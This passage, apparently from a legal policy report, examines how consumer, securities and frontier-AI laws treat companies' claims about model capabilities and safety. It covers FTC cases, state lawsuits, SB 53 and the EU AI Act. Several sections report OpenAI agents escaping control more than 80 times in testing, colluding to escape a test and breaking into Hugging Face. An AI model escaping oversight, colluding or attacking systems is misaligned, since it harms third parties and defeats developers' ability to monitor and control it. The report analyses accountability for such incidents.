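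The penalties are much weaker than the rules. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so enforcing it is left to the FTC, which has many other responsibilities. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't use the provision it had mostly relied on to win refunds. The FTC can still negotiate payments, but a company that makes an unsupported claim for the first time often only promises to stop.

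### The cases since Operation AI Comply

In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* says that three of them were about business opportunities, an old kind of fraud to which the sellers had added AI. According to the FTC, one of these sellers, Ascend, promised customers that its AI would help their online stores earn thousands of dollars a month, and took at least $25 million from them. The cases about what a product could do are more useful here.

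| Company and year of the FTC's action | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, 2024 | A "robot lawyer" that could replace a human one | It never tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's | $193,000, and a notice to subscribers |
| Evolv, 2024 | AI scanners that find weapons and ignore harmless items | The scanners missed weapons in schools, including a knife later used in a stabbing | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
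| IntelliVision, 2024 | Face recognition without racial or gender bias, trained on millions of faces | It used images of about 100,000 people, and lacked evidence on bias | No unsupported claims |
| accessiBe, 2025 | AI that makes any website meet accessibility guidelines | It did not do so for many sites | $1 million |
| Workado, 2025 | 98% accuracy at detecting AI-written text | About 53% on non-academic text | No unsupported claims; a notice to customers |

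All five companies settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations in the third column. None of the five trains frontier models, and the alleged faults are mostly basic. DoNotPay, for example, was accused of making its claim without testing it.

The FTC has kept bringing these cases under a new administration. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases on exaggerated or invented AI abilities in 2025 alone. Many of the most recent cases concern claims made to other businesses. In August 2025, for example, the FTC sued Air AI, which had told small firms that its software could replace their sales staff. This matters for frontier developers, which earn much of their money from corporate customers and might have hoped that those customers were legally responsible for protecting themselves.

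The fifth case in the original sweep was against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could turn a few words from a user into a detailed product review. The FTC objected that people could use the tool to produce fake reviews, but on December 22, 2025, it set aside its own final order against the company. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the agency found that the facts alleged did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

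The FTC had accused Rytr of selling a tool that others might misuse, not of misdescribing it, so the reversal doesn't change the law on capability statements. The agency made the same distinction in its announcement, promising to pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI" (quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*). But the reversal shows that an order meant to last for decades can end when the administration changes.

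### Ninety-eight percent and 53 percent

Workado sold a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the program as more than 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says this claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Workado's website also said the detector was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays.

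According to the FTC, Workado had not built the model. CyberScoop reports that it came from Hugging Face. Its makers had trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles, according to Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, and Workado had never checked whether it worked as well on the marketing copy its customers submitted. The model correctly identified non-academic AI-written text 53.2% of the time.

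The 98% may have been a real result for abstracts. If so, somebody applied the number to a different task, which is the same mistake as reading a score on freelance projects as a share of jobs. Under the substantiation rule, the FTC didn't need to find out who made the mistake or why. It was enough that Workado lacked competent and reliable evidence for the claim it published.

The FTC's own number needs checking too. Its press release gives 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the longer analysis applies the figure only to AI-generated text, which makes it the share of AI texts that the detector caught. Whether the detector beats chance also depends on how often it wrongly flags human writing. Suppose a customer submits 100 texts by AI and 100 by people, and the detector catches 53 of the AI texts.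 If it also flags 53 of the human texts, it is no better than a coin toss. If it flags only two, then 53 of the 55 texts it flags are by AI and its overall accuracy is 75.5%, which is poor but well above chance.

Workado's 98% accuracy claim is wrong either way. Even if its detector had never labeled a human writer's work as AI-generated, its accuracy on that even mix of human and AI text could not have been above 76.5%. A buyer, particularly a teacher or an editor, would still want to know how often the detector falsely accuses human writers, and neither the 98% nor the 53% figure shows that.

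Workado apparently paid nothing. The commission approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has evidence for them. The company must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC. Each later violation could cost it up to $53,088. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making such a claim, a practice other AI companies could usefully adopt.

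### Texas, the advertising industry and Italy

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state law. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000 (a hallucination is something the model makes up). The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them, or to hire an independent auditor.

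To support the claim, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries without one severe error, because the upper limit on the error rate is then about 3 divided by the number of summaries checked. At five minutes each, checking them by hand would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one full-time reader. Pieces may have had a faster method, which is why the duty to explain the calculation is more useful than it sounds. A hospital that knows how many summaries people checked can work out for itself how low an error rate the checks could support.

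The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD), which cannot force anyone to comply. Fleischaker lists the faults the NAD has found in AI advertising, including productivity claims that rest on what users feel. For example, Microsoft said that between 67% and 75% of users of its Copilot assistant reported being more productive after some weeks of use. In June 2025, the NAD found that the study behind this claim showed a perception of productivity and did not support an objective claim, and it recommended that Microsoft drop or change the wording. Microsoft disagreed but said it would comply.

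The NAD was right to be strict about this. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them by 19%. Tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown finding is out of date, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. The NAD's findings can also matter outside the industry, because regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite them.

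In the European Union, a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices covers misleading omissions as well as false claims, and national authorities enforce it. Italy's competition authority used these rules against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025, alleging that it did not warn users clearly enough that its model can invent facts. In January 2026, the authority announced that it had closed the case without finding a violation or imposing a fine, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings. Still, the directive offers a route that Rule 10b-5 doesn't, because under the directive a company can mislead simply by leaving out something the average consumer needs to know.

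Customers can sue for themselves under many state laws, though they usually have to show that a claim influenced them and cost them money. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a suit by the owner of a bridal design business, who says that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as a capable business assistant. She bought a subscription in 2025 to help with strategy and documents. Her loss is easy to identify, but it will be harder for her to point to a statement that promised reliable legal advice.

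### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It also asks the court to end what it calls a public nuisance. Many of the harms it alleges, which include suicides, shootings and children's dependence on ChatGPT, have little to do with what OpenAI said about the model's abilities. But part of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is a straightforward advertising case, alleging that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a reliable help with almost anything without mentioning that it can be wrong.

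Some of the statements Florida collects are much easier to test than others. One campaign shows ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which OpenAI's lawyers will presumably call puffery, although "Ph.D. level" names a standard. OpenAI also wrote that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks. That is a factual claim about a benchmark, so it can be tested by checking whether OpenAI had results to support it.

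Florida's evidence of unreliability doesn't match these claims very well. The state cites an international study as showing that AI chatbots make errors on about 45% of questions about world events. That study, led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, pooled results from four assistants and counted any significant problem, including poor sourcing. It found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, which is still bad for a product sold as trustworthy. But the questions were about the news, not farming or data science. The state also quotes some wild answers from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. A few bad answers from so many can show that ChatGPT sometimes goes badly wrong, but not how often.

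OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT displays a notice saying it can make mistakes. But under the FTC's approach, which many states follow, a correction in one place doesn't necessarily cure a misleading impression created in another. Someone who sees the farm advertisement may subscribe before seeing the notice.

Florida is suing Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI, which is unusual for a case about a chatbot. The state says that he "controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the conduct. According to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026), the attorney general, James Uthmeier, also said that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. If the state can prove either claim, it would hold liable the person who made some of the statements, which investor suits rarely do. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing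 OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. OpenAI responded to those suits in October, saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

### Five companies' warnings, used against them

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. They sued in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They are seeking an injunction rather than money.

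The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by treating the companies' warnings about danger as true. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the nonprofits write. They argue that companies that know of these dangers and can't reliably control their models are acting unlawfully or unfairly by carrying on.

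So the warnings serve as evidence of what the companies knew, and the suit doesn't need to show that any warning was false. Anthropic told its investors this might happen. A company that stopped warning the public in response, while its staff kept worrying, would look worse if its emails came out.

Unlike a state, the nonprofits must show that they have lost money or property themselves, a requirement that has applied to private parties suing under this law since 2004. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test if it spent staff time or other resources responding to the practice it objects to. The suit is only a few weeks old, and it is not yet clear whether these four nonprofits did so, or whether a judge would restrain five companies because of what might happen.

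### California and the 80 losses of control

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over statements it had made to reassure people. The case arose from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days.

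The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight", and that it promised "robust monitoring" and test environments strong enough to contain the models. The quoted phrases are the state's words for what OpenAI said, from the complaint's introduction. OpenAI's exact wording will matter a lot at trial, because a claim to monitor models is much easier to defend than a claim to monitor them constantly.

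The state's strongest evidence is OpenAI's own account that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This makes "constant oversight" hard to defend, if OpenAI said anything that strong. It doesn't prove that the assurances were false, because a company can have monitoring that fails.

The most quoted number comes from California, which says that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, more than 50 were not disclosed. But the figure of 80 needs care because it is the state's report of an admission, it presumably mixes serious break-ins with small escapes, and nobody has published how many test runs it came from. The undisclosed incidents help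 the deception claim most if OpenAI already knew about them when it gave the assurances, or if it presented the 27 as a full list.

In its case against OpenAI, California relies on two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The state could win by persuading a judge that OpenAI's testing was unfair to the public or a nuisance, so a judgment for California would not necessarily mean that the company misled anyone. California's newer law on frontier developers, SB 53, has its own rules on false statements about risk.

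Another weakness of the deception claim is that the assurances may not have mattered to customers. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday may not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models, though a hospital deciding whether to connect an OpenAI agent to its systems probably does. Hugging Face was hurt as a bystander, so the nuisance claim fits its situation much better.

California is seeking an order changing OpenAI's practices, restitution, any profits from the violations, and up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. The two would owe less than $300,000 if each undisclosed incident is one violation, but up to $2.5 billion each if a million Californians read a misleading assurance and each reader counts as one. Courts have allowed large counts before. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302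 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted thousands of misleading brochures and other communications as violations.

OpenAI has responded that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That argument answers the nuisance claim better than the deception claim, because a company's assurance about its own controls is no truer when its rivals have the same problem. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta disputes that it was transparent, saying OpenAI gave his office mostly material that was already public. News reports up to early December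 2026 show no ruling in the case.

### When a company defends itself in public

OpenAI may also argue that the First Amendment protects its statements about safety because they are part of a public debate. The leading California case on this question involved Nike. In 1996 and 1997, critics accused the company of tolerating abuse and illegally low pay in the Asian factories that made its products. Nike replied in press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletic directors, whose teams bought its shoes. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, alleging that the replies were false.

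Much depends on whether a court classifies such replies as commercial speech. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a state can punish it even if the speaker made an honest mistake. Speech on public questions has much stronger protection, and a state generally can't punish an innocent error in it. The main advantage of consumer law over securities fraud law is that nobody has to prove intent, and that advantage largely disappears if a company's reply is not commercial.

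In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that Nike's replies to its critics were commercial speech, based on the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike was a business addressing buyers, or people such as reporters who might influence them, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to keep its sales up. The dissenting judges thought it unfair to allow mistakes by Nike's critics in this debate but not by Nike.

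No court ever decided whether Nike had told the truth. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the free-speech question, and Nike then settled by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. The California ruling therefore binds only that state's courts. The FTC (2016) notes in a policy statement that it uses a related list of factors from a 1988 case about a tobacco company's essay-style advertisement on smoking and heart disease.

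A product page is an easy case under either approach. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 exists to sell the model, so a false score on it would have no constitutional protection.

A system card is harder to classify. The developer is a business, and the card consists largely of factual claims about its product. Its readers are mostly researchers and regulators, but some are commentators who influence buyers, much as the reporters in the Nike case did. It is unclear whether the company publishes the card to promote sales. A California court would probably find that it does if the launch post uses the card to reassure customers, but might not if the company published the card only because a law required it. A judgment such as "the risk is low" is hard to prove false however a court classifies the card.

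Most of what a chief executive writes in an essay about AI and society is not commercial. Altman's blog post of February 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, clearly was not, because he wrote it ten months before OpenAI was founded and had no model to sell. His line about Ph.D.-level experts in your pocket was clearly commercial, because he was describing a new product. A court would have to classify some essays sentence by sentence. For example, a plea for regulation might include the political statement "governments should require monitoring" alongside "we already monitor every test we run", which is a factual claim about the company's own operations that could win customers.

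The assurances in California's suit are of that last kind. Nike described how its contractors treated the people who made its shoes, and OpenAI allegedly described how it supervised the models it was developing. Neither described the product a customer would receive. If a California court follows *Kasky*, OpenAI will probably have to defend the assurances as true, and showing that it believed them won't be enough.

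That may make companies more careful, or it may just make them say less. After the 2002 ruling, Nike held back its next corporate responsibility report and blamed the case. An AI company could likewise cut every voluntary statement about its safeguards.

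## Using laws written for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, so they can't protect themselves by saying nothing. It also bans some false statements about that risk, even if nobody bought a share or a subscription because of them.

### Who has to publish what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At a quadrillion operations a second each, 10,000 chips would take about 116 days to do that many. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A lab with billions from investors but no product to sell therefore doesn't count as "large", however capable its models are.

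Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards for each, how the company uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The company can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

A large developer must also publish a report with each new model, which can be part of the system card. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved. This partly solves the problem of companies staying silent, because a company that promised in its framework to test whether a model can help with biological weapons can't leave out the result. But the law requires only a summary. The company doesn't have to give the number of attempts,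 the tools the model had or the version tested, and without those a reader can't tell how much a model's failure on a test rules out.

Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

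Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public can't get these documents through a records request. From January 2027, the office will report on incidents once a year, without naming companies.

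The legislature weakened the bill shortly before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly lists late amendments that made the internal assessments confidential, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The confidentiality matters a great deal for detecting when a company understates its models' capabilities, because its strongest model is often one the public has not seen.

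*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check them. The law relies much more on trust than on government checks. It doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services a right to inspect test logs or run its own tests, and companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could at least ask for it later.

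### Three statements under the ban

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a company reports that its model solves 80% of a set of programming tasks when its logs show 60%. SB 53 doesn't cover this, because the statement is about usefulness. Customers and investors would have to use the older laws. A false score on the same tasks could fall under the ban if the company used it to make a claim about danger, for example by understating the score to argue that the model was too weak to attack a computer network.

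Suppose the company writes that its model gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, although its own trial found that the model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 40%. The ban should cover this if the difference is material, a word the law doesn't define. The company might answer that helping novices is not "expert-level assistance", or that the model only repeated what anyone could find online, which the law excludes. The second argument would be weak if the novices in the comparison group also had internet access.

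The company might also plead good faith if the executive who made the statement had never seen the trial. But the exception requires the statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, and an executive who denies a danger without asking the people who tested for it has probably not been reasonable. SB 53 can therefore cover careless statements, while fraud claims by investors normally can't.

The ban also applies to a company that exaggerates danger. If a developer falsely claimed that its model could design a pandemic virus, hoping to impress investors, it would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not cover false claims about how useful a model is.

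A vague framework is the hardest of the three to deal with. One company might promise not to release a model that passes a named test until two outside teams have failed to get around its safeguards. Another might promise to "consider a range of evidence and apply proportionate safeguards", which is so vague that the company could hardly break it. California could argue that the second framework is too vague to count as describing the company's thresholds, but the law sets no minimum level of detail. Ziosi says the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

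Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and depends on how serious the violation was. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the risk of an investigation probably deters companies more than the fine does.

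### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for classifying dangerous abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

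The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the framework as requiring them for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify this in the report it published with the model, where it explained that the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

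This defense works only if OpenAI is right about both what its rule meant and what its model could do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote of the rule that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Calvin is not neutral, but OpenAI didn't help its case by publishing its explanation along with the first model the rule might apply to. If OpenAI had always read the rule that way, emails or drafts from before the model existed should show it.

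To assess the model's autonomy, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It has acknowledged that it can't definitively measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Leading a benchmark doesn't prove that a model has crossed a particular threshold, but it makes "did not demonstrate" a weak reason to leave out a safeguard.

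The good-faith exception covers only statements. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, even if OpenAI acted in good faith. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might be excused for saying it had complied and still owe a penalty for not complying. If the explanation changed the rule instead of clarifying it, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days.

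OpenAI could probably have avoided this allegation by rewriting one sentence in January. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Johnston summarized the requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. News reports up to early December 2026 show no state action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

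### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation that is easier to check. OpenAI had published a new document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI committed in the framework to assess each new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers.

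OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI did assess these models under the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI's agents had shown in July when they broke into Hugging Face.

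This looks like a stronger case than the one in February. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it had to publish a summary of the results when it released each model. Its best defense may be that the older assessments count under the new framework, but that doesn't obviously work for a category the older framework leaves out.

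### Whether the state has enforced it

Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 so far. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the most serious incident of the year, the attack on Hugging Face, did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. An incident generally has to cause death or injury, or be a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that secretly work together to escape a test arguably fit that description, but the state evidently did not think so.

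Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. OpenAI now partly agrees. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed SB 53 before asking for it to be strengthened.

The state has meanwhile used its general powers. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack and said that the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The Attorney General's November complaint against OpenAI doesn't cite SB 53 on its front page, but it alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids.

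The Unfair Competition Law, which the state used instead, may let it recover more in penalties. At the maximum penalties, 400 violations of that law cost as much as one violation of SB 53, and a court might count many more than 400. The state could also include a breach of SB 53 in such a case as an "unlawful" business practice, but a court would have to decide whether that is compatible with SB 53's own limits on penalties.

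### Employees who know a statement is false

Outsiders rarely learn that a test contradicts a public statement unless an employee tells someone. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It can therefore protect an evaluator who tells the Attorney General that the company has lied about biological risk, but not one who reports only an inflated coding score. California's general whistleblower law may cover the report about the coding score.

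The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors from it. If a fired employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

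The law protects reports only to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in similar roles with authority to investigate the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. So if Tomek Korbak's account of his firing is right, SB 53 probably would not protect what he told METR, although it might have protected the same information in a letter to the Attorney General. The legislature could fix this by also protecting reports to any evaluator the company has engaged.

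### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely resembles SB 53. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) says that developers will have to publish a framework and a report with each new model, and send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. The law bans materially false or misleading reports to the state. Its main improvement over SB 53 is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier developers. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

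Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. The summary doesn't inform the public, but it makes it much harder for officers and directors to claim they didn't know about the reports. If a chief executive tells investors that staff have raised no serious concerns, and last quarter's summary lists six, the investors have strong evidence of scienter. SB 53 has a similar rule for reports made through the internal channel it requires.

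The European Union's AI Act applies to more models and allows much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The code has the same four main risks as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which suggests that OpenAI wrote that document with EU law in mind as well as California's. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

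| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| **Misleading the public about risk** | Banned, if material | Developers must publish a framework and model reports | No general ban in this law |
| **Misleading the regulator** | Banned, if material and about catastrophic risk | Banned, if material | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can bring a fine |
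| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is €1.5 billion. The Commission can impose it even for an incomplete answer, if the company was at least negligent. A developer that gave the AI Office nine good test results and left out a bad one could therefore face a fine more than a thousand times California's maximum. The AI Act does little directly about a false launch post, which Europeans have to challenge under consumer law. But it does give a company a strong reason not to contradict in public what it has told the AI Office.

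### Challenges from Congress and xAI

Congress could override the state laws, but it hasn't done so. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would override state AI laws but would also create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Barmann (2026) noted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that by mid-November a comprehensive bill had still not passed, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

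Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The details of any bill will matter more than whether it passes. A bill that replaced SB 53 with a duty of care but had no rule on false statements would leave only the general laws on fraud and deception to cover them, and those could also be at risk if the bill overrode state law broadly.

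Courts could also weaken these laws. California's AB 2013, a separate law, requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI has appealed. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The judge also reasoned that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality.

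Sokhansanj, in a commentary on the case, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, so companies can evidently comply with the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the courts apply the strictest First Amendment test and xAI wins, the precedent could put nearly any disclosure law at risk.

SB 53 may be more open to a free-speech challenge than the training-data law, because a risk assessment is partly opinion, while a list of data sources is factual. In 2024, the appeals court that covers California ruled against part of a state law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because the requirement forced them to take positions on controversial questions. A developer could argue that having to publish a framework for catastrophic risk does the same. California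 could answer that SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and mainly requires it to describe what it does. The ban on false statements is easier to defend, because it doesn't force anyone to speak and it excuses reasonable mistakes.

### Comparing the records, and the temptation to be vague

Mandatory documents are useful even if the state never collects a fine, because outsiders can compare them with a company's other statements. In an example from Pao, Brien and Quinn, a company's transparency report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models. If the chief executive then tells investors that the company has such a system for "all" the AI products that customers build on its models, the report shows that the claim is too broad. Similarly, regulators could check Cruise's statements once they had the full story of the accident.

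A reader can check a launch post against the company's system card or framework in an afternoon. For each sentence about danger or safeguards, the reader finds the matching passage and checks whether both refer to the same model, tests and conditions. If the post says "rigorously tested for biological risk" and the card describes one multiple-choice exam, the post is misleading, even though both documents may be literally true.

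The confidential records are harder to use. The state can compare a company's quarterly summary with its public statements, but investors and journalists can't. Investors who sue might eventually obtain the company's copy, but usually too late to help their first complaint. Comparing what a company tells the state about its internal models with what it tells everyone else would be the best way to expose an understatement, but this depends almost entirely on officials choosing to do it.

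The three lawyers advise companies to look for words such as "all", "every" and "fully" in their public statements, because such words can turn a general message into a testable claim. That is good advice if the company then corrects the claim. They also say it is safer to use "plain, nontechnical language" that a court is less likely to measure against a legal or industry definition. Instead of writing "the model did not cross our threshold for biological weapons", a company that follows this advice will write "we take safety seriously", which tells the public less and which nobody can prove false.

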